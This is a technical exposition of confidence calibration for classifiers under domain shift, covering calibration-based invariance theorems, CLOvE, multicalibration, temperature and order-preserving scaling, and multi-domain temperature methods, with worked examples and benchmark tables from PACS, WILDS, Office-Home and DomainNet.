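The main theorem gives conditions under which calibration on the training domains forces a classifier to ignore spurious features altogether. An invented example shows the mechanism. Each patient has two measurements, a symptom and a technician's mark. Both are Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean that depends on whether the patient is ill. The means for ill and healthy patients are on opposite sides of zero and equally far from it. They are 1 apart for the symptom in every hospital, but the difference for the mark varies between hospitals. Half the patients are ill, and the classifier adds the two measurements into a score $s$. Because the measurements are Gaussian, the log-odds of illness are $s$ times the difference between the mean scores of ill and healthy patients, divided by the variance of the score within each group.

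| Hospital | Difference for the mark | Log-odds at score $s$ | Share ill at $s = 1$ | Share ill at $s = 1$, symptom only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training hospital | 2 | 1.5 $s$ | 82% | 73% |
| Second training hospital | 1 | 1.0 $s$ | 73% | 73% |
| New hospital | −2 | −0.5 $s$ | 38% | 73% |

The correct probability for a score of 1 differs between the two training hospitals, so the classifier that uses the mark cannot be calibrated in both. If it output 78% as a compromise, it would be off by a few percentage points in each training hospital and by 40 in the new hospital, where technicians mark the healthy patients. The classifier that uses only the symptom is calibrated in every hospital.

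Two domains are not always enough. Suppose that the mark has a difference of 1 and a variance of 1 in one hospital, and a difference of 2 and a variance of 3 in the other. A classifier that gives the mark 0.41 times the weight of the symptom is then calibrated on both by coincidence. Further hospitals would normally expose it, and the theorem states how many are sufficient. In general the spurious features in domain $i$ follow a Gaussian distribution whose mean is $+\mu_i/2$ for one class and $-\mu_i/2$ for the other, with covariance $\Sigma_i$. Let $d$ be the number of spurious features. If a linear classifier is calibrated on more than $2d$ training domains in general position, its weights on all spurious features are zero. General position means that for every non-zero vector $x$, the vectors

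$$\begin{pmatrix}\Sigma_i x + \mu_i\\ 1\end{pmatrix}$$

from the training domains span all $d+1$ dimensions. This condition excludes coincidences like the one above, and domains with randomly drawn parameters satisfy it with probability 1. A classifier that meets the conditions is then calibrated on every domain of this form, including those where the spurious features point the other way.

A second theorem covers regression where the frequency of causal features, such as smoking for lung cancer, may change between domains. Suppose there are more training domains than spurious features, and at least three more training domains than causal features. Then, under some mild conditions, a linear predictor calibrated on every training domain gives the causal features their true weights and ignores the spurious ones.

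The theorems avoid the two-world argument by making strong assumptions. They assume that there are no hidden variables and that the domain never affects the label directly, so labels in a new hospital can't simply flip. They also assume Gaussian features, a linear predictor, exact calibration on the training domains, and unlimited data. If an image model relied on 500 spurious features, the first theorem would require more than 1,000 training domains, while PACS has three. Wald and colleagues regard the theory more as motivation for their methods than as a full justification.

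Without the Gaussian model, the guarantee is much weaker. A model calibrated on several domains is then also calibrated on any distribution that is a linear combination of them, such as a hospital whose patients are a mixture of those in the training hospitals.

#### The methods

Wald and colleagues propose three ways to use the idea. The easiest is to train many models, keep those above some accuracy threshold, and pick the one with the lowest average ECE over the training domains.

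Another is to adapt isotonic regression, a post-hoc method that replaces the classifier's outputs by a non-decreasing step function of them. The ordinary version fits this function $z$ on pooled validation data. The robust version minimises the error in whichever domain is worst:

$$z^{*} = \arg\min_{z}\;\max_{e}\;\frac{1}{N_e}\sum_{i=1}^{N_e}\bigl(z(f_{e,i})-y_{e,i}\bigr)^2$$

where $f_{e,i}$ is the output for example $i$ in domain $e$ and $N_e$ the number of examples there. The problem is convex and therefore easy to solve. The error in the formula is a Brier score, though, so the domain that dominates the fit is the hardest one, which need not be the worst calibrated. Isotonic regression can also move a prediction across the 50% line and so change the predicted class.

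The most ambitious method adds a penalty to the training loss, which they call CLOvE (Calibration Loss Over Environments). For a domain with $m$ examples the penalty is

$$r_e = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i-\hat{p}_i)(c_j-\hat{p}_j)\,k(\hat{p}_i,\hat{p}_j)$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the confidence of prediction $i$, $c_i$ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $k$ is a kernel, a function that is large when two confidences are close together. CLOvE sums this over the training domains. Take ten predictions at 90% confidence, with $k = 1$. If nine are right, the differences $c_i - \hat{p}_i$ cancel and the penalty is zero. If six are right, they add up to −3 and the penalty is 9/100 = 0.09. Unlike ECE, the penalty has no bins and changes smoothly, so a network can learn from it. The ordinary loss has to stay in place beside it, since even a useless classifier can be calibrated.

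### Did it work on unseen domains?

The first test was Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. Colour helps to predict the label to a different degree in each training domain, and the relation is reversed in the test domain. Wald and colleagues show that, in a simplified version with one binary feature for the digit and one for its colour, the CLOvE penalty is zero only for the classifier that ignores colour and the constant classifier. The penalty of an older method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), is also zero for a classifier that uses colour and has a lower training loss. On Colored MNIST itself, they trained 100 models with each of three algorithms. Average ECE on the training domains correlated at −0.92 with accuracy on the test domain, compared with −0.59 for the IRM penalty. The result is impressive, but the data suit the method unusually well because they contain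 a single spurious feature whose strength differs between the training domains.

The tests on the WILDS data sets are more realistic. The table gives accuracy after ordinary training, measured in the worst region of the test set for FMoW, at the unseen hospital for Camelyon17, and in the worst demographic group for CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not.

| Data set | Original model | Isotonic, pooled | Isotonic, robust | CLOvE |
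|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 32.6% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| Camelyon17 | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| CivilComments | 63.7% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 80.4% |

CLOvE also gave the highest accuracy on FMoW and Camelyon17 when Wald and colleagues started from models trained with two domain-generalisation methods. The gain on FMoW is far larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was about 2 points. On Camelyon17 the original model varied by 14 points between four runs, so the 9-point gain is much less certain. The robust fit also had no advantage over the pooled one on that dataset. CivilComments doesn't test an unseen domain, since its groups also occur in the training data. On PovertyMap, where models predict wealth from satellite images of unseen countries, robust isotonic regression barely changed the correlation between predicted and true wealth for models with ordinary training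 (from 0.832 to 0.834).

These results measure accuracy on the unseen domains, so they are only indirect evidence about whether calibration carries over. Better calibration on the training domains was associated with higher accuracy elsewhere, which fits the theory about spurious features. But a model can become more accurate on a new hospital's images and still be overconfident about them. In addition, applying CLOvE involved fine-tuning the models' top layers while the rest stayed frozen, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of further training.

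A later comparison is also less favourable. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, tested CLOvE on two regression tasks. In the first, predicting personal incomes with occupations as the training domains, it reduced the error on new data from 0.487 with ordinary training to 0.455. The second, PovertyMap, was scored by the lower of the correlations for urban and rural areas, a stricter measure than Wald and colleagues had used. CLOvE scored 0.46 and ordinary training 0.48. CLOvE did better, by 0.51 to 0.49, only when Wu and colleagues chose the settings on data from outside the training domains. They attribute this to the penalty's weight, whose best value depends on the shift. All these PovertyMap differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

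### Multicalibration and the shifts it covers

Multicalibration, a criterion from research on algorithmic fairness, gives a guarantee for a whole class of shifts without assuming Gaussian features. It requires calibration within many overlapping groups at once. For a binary outcome $Y$, a predicted probability $f(X)$ and a class $\mathcal{H}$ of functions that describe groups, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-f(X))\,h(X) \mid f(X)\bigr] = 0 \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}$$

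If $h$ is 1 for patients over 80 and 0 for everyone else, this is ordinary calibration among patients over 80. Functions with values between 0 and 1 describe weighted groups.

The connection with new domains comes from Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, who wanted valid statistical inferences about many target populations from a single source. As Wu and colleagues summarise the result, a predictor that is multicalibrated on the source stays calibrated on the target if $\mathcal{H}$ contains the density ratio $w = P_t/P_s$. The proof takes one line. Under covariate shift,

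$$\mathbb{E}_t[Y - v \mid f(X)=v] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_s[w(X)\,(Y-v) \mid f(X)=v]}{\mathbb{E}_s[w(X) \mid f(X)=v]}$$

and multicalibration makes the numerator zero. Importance weighting requires an estimate of $w$ for one particular target. Here it is enough that $w$ belongs to a class of functions chosen in advance.

Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, spell out which targets this covers. Every non-negative function $h$ in the class corresponds to one target distribution,

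$$P_t(x) = \frac{h(x)}{\mathbb{E}_s[h]}\,P_s(x)$$

which is the source with some inputs made more common and others less common. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains an indicator for each of several age groups, the guarantee holds for any hospital that differs from the source only in the proportions of those groups.

In practice multicalibration is only approximate. If the condition holds up to an error of $\alpha$, the average prediction on the target can be off by up to $\alpha / \mathbb{E}_s[h]$. Suppose patients over 80 make up 5% of the source and $\alpha$ is one percentage point. In a hospital that treats only patients over 80, the average prediction could be off by 20 points. If no function in the class matches the true density ratio, the error bound gains a term that grows with the distance from the true ratio to the closest function. This first result of Ye and Li covers only the average over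 the whole target. To keep finer groups calibrated on the target, one has to multicalibrate on the source for every combination of group and shift.

A finished model is usually multicalibrated by boosting. An auditing step searches for the group, or the group and range of predictions, with the most systematic errors. The algorithm adjusts the predictions there slightly, then audits again, and stops once the largest remaining violation is below the tolerance $\alpha$. The amount of data required for Ye and Li's guarantee grows with $1/\alpha^2$, so halving the tolerance takes about four times as many examples. In their simulations, finer groups improved calibration but could slightly raise the overall prediction error, and stopping early helped limit that increase. They also report that in earlier studies with covariate shift, multicalibrated predictors did as well as estimators that reweight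 the source data for a known target, and often better.

Wu and colleagues extend the idea beyond covariate shift by letting the functions also depend on the label, written $h(x,y)$. Suppose that $\mathcal{H}$ contains the ratio $p(x,y)/p_s(x,y)$ for every target distribution of interest, and that the squared calibration error, weighted by any of these ratios, is at most $\alpha$. Then no recalibration of the predictor's outputs, even one fitted on labelled target data, could lower its mean squared error on any of those targets by more than $2\sqrt{\alpha}$. This guarantee is close to the goal of source-only calibration. Wu and colleagues also prove that such multicalibration on pooled source data is equivalent to the invariance that Wald and colleagues sought.

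Multicalibration soon becomes impossible to achieve over larger classes of this kind. If $h(x,y) = y$ is in the class, the only multicalibrated predictor is one that predicts every label exactly. Wu and colleagues show that the functions for which a calibrated predictor is multicalibrated form a linear space, spanned by the density ratios of the distributions on which no recalibration could improve the predictor. When the class comes from observed training domains, the guarantee therefore covers linear combinations of those domains, the same distributions that remained for Wald and colleagues without the Gaussian model.

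In Wu and colleagues' own experiments, their algorithm, MC-Pseudolabel, had an error of 0.428 on the income task, compared with 0.487 for ordinary training and 0.332 for training on target data. On PovertyMap it scored 0.50, barely above the 0.48 for ordinary training and below the 0.71 for training on target data. As with CLOvE, these figures measure predictive accuracy on regression tasks, not calibration.

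All these guarantees for multicalibration require source data wherever the target has data, because reweighting can't make a density of zero positive. Reweighting photographs, for example, can't produce sketches. The guarantees can cover a hospital with older patients if the source includes enough old patients and the class of groups accounts for age. No choice of groups extends them to a hospital whose new scanner produces images unlike any in the source.

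## What does it cost to leave the predictions unchanged?

Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, so it can't lower accuracy on a new domain, and it can't raise it either. Papers often describe a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, but that word covers three separate costs. A calibrator that may change predictions can turn right answers into wrong ones. A calibrator that has to keep them has fewer corrections to choose from. A calibrator that needs whole source domains for itself takes them away from the classifier. (Training-time methods can shift accuracy too, and Roschewitz and colleagues found that better calibration under shift often worsens calibration on in-distribution data.)

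### Why a temperature keeps the predicted class

Suppose class $i$ has a larger logit than class $j$. For any positive $T$,

$$z_i > z_j \;\Rightarrow\; \frac{z_i}{T} > \frac{z_j}{T} \;\Rightarrow\; e^{z_i/T} > e^{z_j/T} \;\Rightarrow\; p_i(T) > p_j(T)$$

The last step holds because both probabilities have the same positive denominator. This is true of every pair of classes, so the whole ranking stays the same, including the classes ranked second and third.

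The confidence in the predicted class $m$ can be written as

$$p_m(T) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq m} e^{-(z_m-z_j)/T}}$$

As $T$ rises, the terms in the sum grow and the confidence falls, from almost 100% at very low temperatures towards $1/K$ at very high ones. A single temperature therefore moves the confidence of all images in the same direction.

The lower limit of $1/K$ on confidence applies to every calibrator that still gives the predicted class the highest probability. With two classes, confidence can't go below 50%, so if a classifier gets only 30% of the target images right, any such calibrator leaves it at least 20 points overconfident.

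The fit also breaks down if the classifier makes no mistakes on the validation set. Every reduction in $T$ then lowers the loss, so the best temperature is zero and the scaled model is completely certain of every prediction. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that a single misclassified example is enough to give the loss a unique minimum. They also suggest allowing only temperatures of 1 or more as a simple safeguard. This seems sensible for source-only calibration, where a network may classify its source domains almost perfectly and then fail on the target.

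### Calibrators that can change the prediction

Matrix scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced alongside temperature scaling, replaces the logits $z$ with $Wz + b$, where $W$ is a $K \times K$ matrix and $b$ is a vector of offsets. Vector scaling restricts $W$ to a diagonal matrix, so each class gets its own scale and offset. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, points out that vector scaling can correct miscalibration that differs between classes.

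If the network misses many horses in the validation set, vector scaling might add 2.5 to every horse logit. The picture with logits of 3 for dog, 1 for horse and 0 for house would then have logits of 3, 3.5 and 0, and its prediction would change from dog to horse, with 61% confidence. This offset may well raise accuracy on the source domain. On a domain where the network already recognizes horses well, it changes correct dog predictions to horse.

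Matrix scaling also has many parameters to fit, with 56 for the seven classes of PACS, 4,290 for the 65 of Office-Home and just over a million for ImageNet. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, compares it to adding another fully connected layer to the network, with the same risk of overfitting. On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues had 5,000 validation images for 10,100 parameters, and matrix scaling raised the ECE of their 110-layer network from 16.5% to 25.5%. Vector scaling and temperature scaling both lowered the original ECE to 1.3%, but vector scaling learned nearly the same scale for every class, so it was practically equivalent to temperature scaling.

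A penalty on the off-diagonal entries of $W$ prevents the worst of this. *Intra Order-Preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks* (Rahimi, Shaban and colleagues, 2020) tested matrix scaling with such a penalty on fourteen combinations of network and data set. Accuracy changed by between −1.1 and +0.4 points. When the calibrator was an ordinary neural network with no constraint on its predictions, the accuracy of a 152-layer network on ImageNet fell by 33.4 points from 76.2%, and its ECE doubled to 13.0%. The freedom to change predictions therefore gained matrix scaling less than half a point of accuracy, even in in-distribution tests, where a correction learned on validation images is most likely to suit the test images.

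One might hope for a linear method that has more parameters than temperature scaling but never changes a prediction. Mattei and Loureiro prove that there is none. The reason is easiest to see with three or more classes:

1. Consider the difference between the new logits of classes $i$ and $j$. It is a linear function of the old logits, plus a constant.
2. Whenever $i$ and $j$ tie for the largest old logit, they must also tie afterwards, so the difference is zero there. This forces it to be a multiple of $z_i - z_j$, and the multiple has to be positive to keep the order.
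3. The difference between $i$ and $k$ is the difference between $i$ and $j$ plus the one between $j$ and $k$. This only works for all possible logits if the multiple is the same for every pair.

Temperature scaling multiplies all logits by the same positive number. Any more flexible calibrator that is guaranteed to keep the predictions must be nonlinear, because a linear one can only rescale the logits this way or add the same amount to each. Adding the same amount has no effect, since the softmax depends only on differences between logits.

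### Nonlinear calibrators that keep the order

Rahimi and colleagues worked out what all continuous calibrators of this kind look like. They call a function of the logits intra order-preserving if the new logits always have the same ranking as the old ones, ties included. Every such function follows the same recipe. Sort the logits from largest to smallest, $y_1 \ge y_2 \ge \dots \ge y_K$. Replace each gap $y_i - y_{i+1}$ by a new gap $w_i$, which is positive if the old one was and zero if the old one was zero. Choose the lowest logit freely, add up the gaps from there, and put the results back in the original order. In their implementation a small neural network computes the new gaps as

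$$w_i = (y_i - y_{i+1})\, m_i(z), \qquad m_i(z) > 0$$

If every $m_i$ is the same constant, this is temperature scaling with $T = 1/m$.

Of the ten invented validation pictures with logits 3, 1 and 0, six showed dogs, three horses and one a house. Temperature scaling has to shrink both gaps between the logits (2 and 1) by the same factor, so even the best temperature, 2.05, gave 62%, 23% and 14%. An order-preserving calibrator can change each gap separately, to 0.69 and 1.10, which gives the exact proportions of 60%, 30% and 10% while still predicting "dog" for every picture.

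With little calibration data, too much freedom is a problem here as well, so Rahimi and colleagues also tested two restricted versions. The order-invariant one treats all classes alike. The diagonal one applies a single increasing function to every logit. On average over the fourteen combinations, the remaining ECE as a share of the original was:

| Calibrator | Share of original ECE left | Can change predictions? |
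|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 27% | No |
| Order-invariant | 33% | No |
| General order-preserving | 41% | No |
| Temperature scaling | 42% | No |
| Matrix scaling with penalty | 50% | Yes |
| Unconstrained network | 66% | Yes |

The diagonal calibrator, the most restricted of the order-preserving calibrators, performed best, and the most general one hardly beat a single temperature. The clearest case for a nonlinear calibrator was a large ImageNet network that was underconfident before calibration. Temperature scaling raised its ECE from 6.1% to 7.1%, while the diagonal calibrator lowered it to 1.2%.

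According to *Mix-n-Match* (2020), a calibrator should preserve accuracy, need little data and be expressive, and no existing method did all three. One of the paper's proposals, ensemble temperature scaling, takes a weighted average of the probabilities that the same network gives at different temperatures, including an infinite one, which gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$. Changing the temperature never ranks a lower-scoring class above a higher-scoring one, so the average keeps the order of the classes. In a two-class task, giving the infinite temperature a weight of 10% prevents confidence from exceeding 95%, however large the logits are, which a single temperature can't do.

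A flexible calibrator learns the detailed relation between logits and accuracy on the source domain, so its flexibility is an advantage on a new domain only if those details stay the same there. Rahimi and colleagues don't test this.

### Calibration and refinement

Since even a useless classifier can have an ECE of zero, it helps to look at the Brier score as well. That score splits into two parts, shown here for three classifiers on a task with equal numbers of dogs and horses:

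| Classifier | ECE | Brier score | Calibration loss | Refinement loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives dog 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Right 90% of the time, at full confidence | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| The same, rescaled to 90% confidence | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

By ECE alone, the first classifier looks better than the second. To see where the last two columns come from, let $p$ be the stated probability of dog, $Y$ be 1 for a dog and 0 for a horse, and $c$ the actual share of dogs among pictures that receive the output $p$. Then

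$$\mathbb{E}[(p-Y)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(p-c)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[c(1-c)]}_{\text{refinement loss}}$$

This follows from writing $p - Y$ as $(p - c) + (c - Y)$, squaring it and taking the average. The cross term averages to zero because, among pictures with the same output, the average of $Y$ is $c$. The calibration loss is the error from stating the wrong probability. The refinement loss is the error that remains when the probabilities are right but the classifier can't fully separate dogs from horses.

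This split exists for every proper score, meaning one whose expected value is best when the stated probabilities are the true ones. For multiclass NLL, the refinement loss is the average entropy of the true class frequencies among inputs that receive the same output. For the ten pictures it is 0.898. The total NLL was 1.070 before scaling and 0.914 at the best temperature, so scaling reduced the calibration loss from 0.172 to 0.016. The order-preserving calibrator with gaps of 0.69 and 1.10 removes the remainder.

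Temperature scaling never maps two different probability vectors to the same one, so the same groups of images share an output before and after scaling, and the refinement loss doesn't change. No other function of the outputs, including matrix scaling, can lower that loss either. If matrix scaling improves accuracy, it does so by correcting wrong class probabilities.

If the hospital sends the least confident 10% of images to a doctor, temperature scaling in a two-class task doesn't change which images the doctor sees, because it keeps them in the same order of confidence. If the hospital instead sends every image below 80% confidence, the temperature affects how many the doctor sees.

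### What one temperature cannot do

Suppose a network with seven classes classifies equal numbers of easy and hard images. It is right on 95% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other six classes. The predicted class is the only one with a nonzero logit. In the first row of the table, that logit is 6 for every image, so the network has 98.5% confidence in both groups. In the second row, it is still 6 for the easy images but 5 for the hard ones.

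| Top logit, easy and hard | Best single $T$ | Confidence on easy images | Confidence on hard images | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 2.17 | 72.5% | 72.5% | 0% |
| 6 and 5 | 1.92 | 79% | 69% | 17.5% |

When the easy and hard images have the same logits, the fitted confidence equals the average accuracy of the two groups. ECE is then zero, although the confidence is 22.5 points too low for every easy image and 22.5 points too high for every hard one. Any change in the mixture raises the ECE, which reaches 22.5% on a target domain with only hard images.

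No function of the logits can help, because the logits are identical. The calibrator would need other information about the image, such as the network's internal features. It could then use a temperature of 1.27 for the easy images and 3.35 for the hard ones, and the confidence would be right for any mixture of the two. This is multicalibration for two groups. It still preserves accuracy, since it divides all of an image's logits by the same positive number.

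The case with different logits has a higher ECE but is easier to repair. An increasing function that maps 5 to 1.79 and 6 to 4.74 would correct the confidence in both groups without changing any predictions. In both cases, the obstacle is having only one parameter, and keeping the predictions unchanged does not make calibration worse.

### How much error an oracle temperature leaves

Choi and colleagues measured how much error an oracle temperature leaves on real images, using the same 18-layer networks as for the source-fitted temperature:

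| Data | ECE with source-fitted temperature | ECE with oracle temperature |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9.1% | 3.6% |
| Office-Home | 9.8% | 3.1% |
| Digits-DG | 11.1% | 4.7% |
| VLCS | 14.0% | 8.7% |

A temperature chosen with target labels lowers ECE by 5 to 7 points on each benchmark. It removes more than half of the error on the first three, so most of the problem there was the wrong value of $T$, but it removes less than half on VLCS. The remaining error differs widely among the four photo collections in VLCS; it is 2.2% on Caltech but 15.1% on LabelMe. Since the temperature was fitted on the LabelMe images themselves, different images there must need quite different corrections.

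Because the oracle minimises NLL, another method can have a lower ECE. For the ten pictures, the temperature with the lowest NLL, 2.05, leaves an ECE of 2 points, while a temperature of 2.22 gives exactly 60% confidence and an ECE of zero. Their NLLs differ by only about 0.001. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the source-fitted temperature had a lower ECE than the oracle on PACS photographs (1.0% against 1.2%), as did their source-only method on sketches (2.4% against 4.1%). Mattei and Loureiro describe fitting the temperature so that average confidence equals accuracy, and an oracle fitted this way would leave somewhat different errors. It is therefore safer to treat the oracle column as a rough guide to what a single temperature can do.

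### Domains withheld from training

A calibrator that leaves predictions unchanged doesn't reduce a finished classifier's accuracy, but the classifier may already be less accurate because some of the data that could have trained it went to the calibrator.

Choi and colleagues trained networks on three of the PACS domains, and the networks correctly classified 77.95% of the images in the fourth. When the researchers trained on only one domain and reserved the other two for calibration, accuracy fell to 50.20%. All the calibration methods they compared in this arrangement were post-hoc and left the predictions unchanged, so none could recover any of the lost 28 points.

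Calibration did not improve either. With two domains reserved, the five methods' average ECEs ranged from 12.1% to 13.8%, compared with 9.1% for an ordinary source-fitted temperature on the networks trained on three domains. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the five methods, because they were calibrating a much weaker classifier, and a classifier that makes more mistakes has more opportunities to be overconfident. But a user would have to choose between the same two arrangements.

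PACS is a harsh test of this idea because it has only three source domains to divide. Reserving one domain out of five or ten would presumably reduce accuracy much less. The alternative is to hold back some images from every training domain, as Choi and colleagues did in their main experiments. The classifier then learns from all the domains and loses only a few examples of each, but the calibrator is fitted only to the kinds of image that the classifier has learned to handle.

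## Does it help to calibrate on several source domains?

Calibrating on several source domains can remove more than half of the calibration error on a new domain. It works best when the classifier was not trained on those source domains and the new domain is roughly as hard for it as they are. Images from domains the classifier was not trained on usually show much of the extra overconfidence that comes with a change of domain, while held-out images from its training domains show little.

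### One temperature for all images, or one per cluster

Gong and colleagues train a classifier on some of the source domains and use the others as calibration domains. They try three ways of getting a temperature from the calibration images:

- The simplest is a shared temperature, which comes from pooling the images of all calibration domains and running ordinary temperature scaling on the pool.
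- The nearest-cluster method sorts the pooled images into clusters with similar features and fits a separate temperature in each. A new image gets the temperature of the closest cluster.
- The regression method starts from the same clusters and fits a linear function that predicts a cluster's temperature from the features at its centre. A new image gets the temperature that this function predicts from its own features.

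The features are the numbers that the network computes for an image just before its last layer. An algorithm called k-means finds the clusters. It places $k$ centres among the images, assigns each image to the closest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Gong and colleagues used eight clusters for Office-Home and nine for DomainNet. A cluster can contain images from several domains, so realistic paintings and product photographs may share a temperature.

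Suppose two neighbouring clusters have temperatures of 1.2 and 2. The nearest-cluster method assigns 1.2 to an image slightly closer to the first centre and 2 to an image slightly closer to the second. Regression gives both images about 1.6 if the linear function fits the two centres well. Both methods handle each new image separately, so they don't need a batch of target images in advance.

Gong and colleagues also average the scaled logits of the different methods into an ensemble. For an image with logits $z$, averaging $z/T_1$, $z/T_2$ and $z/T_3$ multiplies $z$ by the average of $1/T$, so the ensemble is equivalent to using a single temperature for that image. For example, temperatures of 1.5, 2 and 3 are equivalent to a single temperature of 2.

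### Results on Office-Home and DomainNet

On Office-Home, the classifier trained on one domain, two domains served for calibration, and the fourth was the target, which gives 12 splits. On DomainNet, two domains served for training, three for calibration and one as the target, which gives 60. Gong, Lin and colleagues, in *Supplementary Materials for Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, list the ECE for every split. The averages, in percent, are:

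| Method | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 8.7 | 17.0 |
| Source-fitted temperature | 10.5 | 16.9 |
| Shared temperature | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Nearest cluster | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Regression | 6.9 | 9.3 |
| Oracle temperature | 3.9 | 2.0 |

The ensemble did slightly better than any of these methods on Office-Home, with an ECE of 6.5%. On DomainNet, the nearest-cluster method was clearly the best of the three. It was worse than no calibration on 4 of the 60 splits, compared with 9 for the shared temperature and 11 for regression. The worst failure was on photographs, where regression raised the ECE from 10.1% to 24.1% for a classifier trained on infographics and paintings. A likely reason is that the linear function has one coefficient for each of the network's many features, and nine cluster centres are too few to determine them all.

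#### The improvement ratio

Gong and colleagues summarise their results with the improvement ratio, which measures how far a method gets from the source-fitted temperature to the oracle:

$$\text{IR} = \frac{\text{ECE}_{\text{source-fitted}} - \text{ECE}}{\text{ECE}_{\text{source-fitted}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{oracle}}}$$

The ratio is 0 for a method that only matches the source-fitted temperature and 1 for one that matches the oracle. The ensemble gets 0.60 on Office-Home, and the nearest-cluster method gets 0.70 on DomainNet. The Office-Home figure is somewhat generous because the source-fitted temperature made calibration worse there, so an uncalibrated classifier already gets 0.28. Measured from the uncalibrated classifier instead, the ensemble closes 45% of the gap to the oracle.

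#### Comparison with methods that use target images

The supplement also compares these results with two methods that use unlabelled target images. On the same 12 source-target pairs, the average ECE was 16.2% for TransCal, which estimates the target ECE with importance weights, and 9.8% for Pampari and Ermon's weighted temperature scaling. Both are worse than the ensemble's 6.5%, but the comparison is unreliable. Gong and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the two methods, and 9.8% is also the average in Pampari and Ermon's paper, so both figures probably come from earlier papers that used other classifiers. TransCal's classifiers had also been adapted to the target with unlabelled images and were more accurate.

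Importance weighting is still likely to do badly here. When Penso compared calibration methods for adapted classifiers on Office-Home, all the baseline methods gave temperatures below the optimum. Even after adaptation, the classifiers were more accurate on source images than on target images, so accuracy estimates based on the source were too high. Accuracy on a separate calibration domain is usually a more realistic estimate, because the classifier wasn't trained on that domain.

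#### Was it worth withholding the domains?

Someone with three labelled domains could instead train on all of them. On Office-Home, Gong and colleagues got an average target accuracy of 51.6% after training on one domain and 63.4% after training on three. The classifiers trained on three domains had an average ECE of 6.95% with a source-fitted temperature, while those trained on one had 6.53% with the ensemble. Withholding two domains from training therefore lowered ECE by about 0.4 points, but it also lowered accuracy by about 12 points.

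The averages don't show that the effect varied by target. Withholding domains reduced ECE on the two targets where the classifiers were least accurate, from 16.0% to 11.3% on clipart and from 5.6% to 4.1% on art. It raised ECE from 2.8% to 4.7% on product pictures and from 3.4% to 6.0% on photographs.

Gong and colleagues also built a data set with ten domains, each a different map in the video game StarCraft II, and six classes, each a type of unit formation. They trained on four maps, calibrated on four others and tested on the last two. Calibration reduced ECE from 23.4% to 6.3%, close to the oracle's 5.2%. When they trained the classifier to rely on features that vary little between maps, calibration reduced ECE from 11.6% to 4.4%, with the oracle at 3.0%. Training for stable features and calibrating on extra domains seem to complement each other. But this is a favourable case, since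 ten maps from one game presumably differ less than photographs and clipart do.

### Why targets of medium difficulty do best

A shared temperature works well for target domains that are about as hard as the average calibration image. In a two-class task where every image has a logit difference of 3, confidence is 95% before scaling. If the classifier gets 70% of the calibration images right, the shared temperature is 3.54, which lowers the confidence to 70% on every domain.

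| Accuracy on target | Gap before calibration | Gap with shared temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 points overconfident | 20 points overconfident |
| 70% | 25 points overconfident | None |
| 90% | 5 points overconfident | 20 points underconfident |

The remaining error is higher for the easiest and hardest targets than for those in between. The DomainNet results roughly follow this pattern. The next table gives the average ECE in percent for each target, ordered from worst to best calibrated before any scaling.

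| Target | No calibration | Shared temperature | Nearest cluster | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infographics | 24.0 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.8 |
| Quick doodles | 21.4 | 10.0 | 8.1 | 0.7 |
| Sketches | 16.7 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Paintings | 16.4 | 5.9 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Photographs | 11.8 | 13.4 | 9.3 | 2.3 |
| Clipart | 11.6 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 2.5 |

The shared temperature worked best on sketches and paintings, in the middle. On photographs it did more harm than good.

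On Office-Home, the shared temperature gave an average ECE of 10.0% on clipart, 4.2% on art, 5.6% on product pictures and 7.5% on photographs. It raised ECE the most when the classifier was trained on product pictures and the target was photographs, from 4.6% without calibration to 10.8%. The uncalibrated classifier was close to the oracle's 4.2%, perhaps because its network was pre-trained on photographs. The calibration domains were art and clipart, which are harder for these classifiers, so the shared temperature was probably much too high. The nearest-cluster method gave 8.7% and the ensemble 7.9%, both also worse than no calibration.

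#### Difficulty or resemblance?

Another explanation, suggested by the density-ratio bound, is that calibration fails when the calibration images don't resemble the target. DomainNet allows a test of this because quick doodles were in the calibration pool for some classifiers and in the training data for others. The table gives the average ECE in percent for each case.

| Target | Shared, doodles in pool | Shared, no doodles in pool | Nearest cluster, doodles in pool | Nearest cluster, no doodles in pool |
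|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infographics | 5.7 | 10.0 | 8.9 | 6.5 |
| Sketches | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| Paintings | 7.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| Clipart | 9.6 | 2.6 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| Photographs | 16.4 | 8.8 | 9.6 | 8.9 |

A source domain can improve a shared temperature for a target domain it doesn't resemble. Doodles look nothing like infographics, but the classifiers are badly overconfident on both. Including doodles raises the shared temperature, which helped on infographics but hurt on photographs and clipart, where the classifiers are much less overconfident. The difference in training data is unlikely to explain the result on photographs, since ECE before calibration was similar with doodles in the pool (11.1%) and without them (12.8%).

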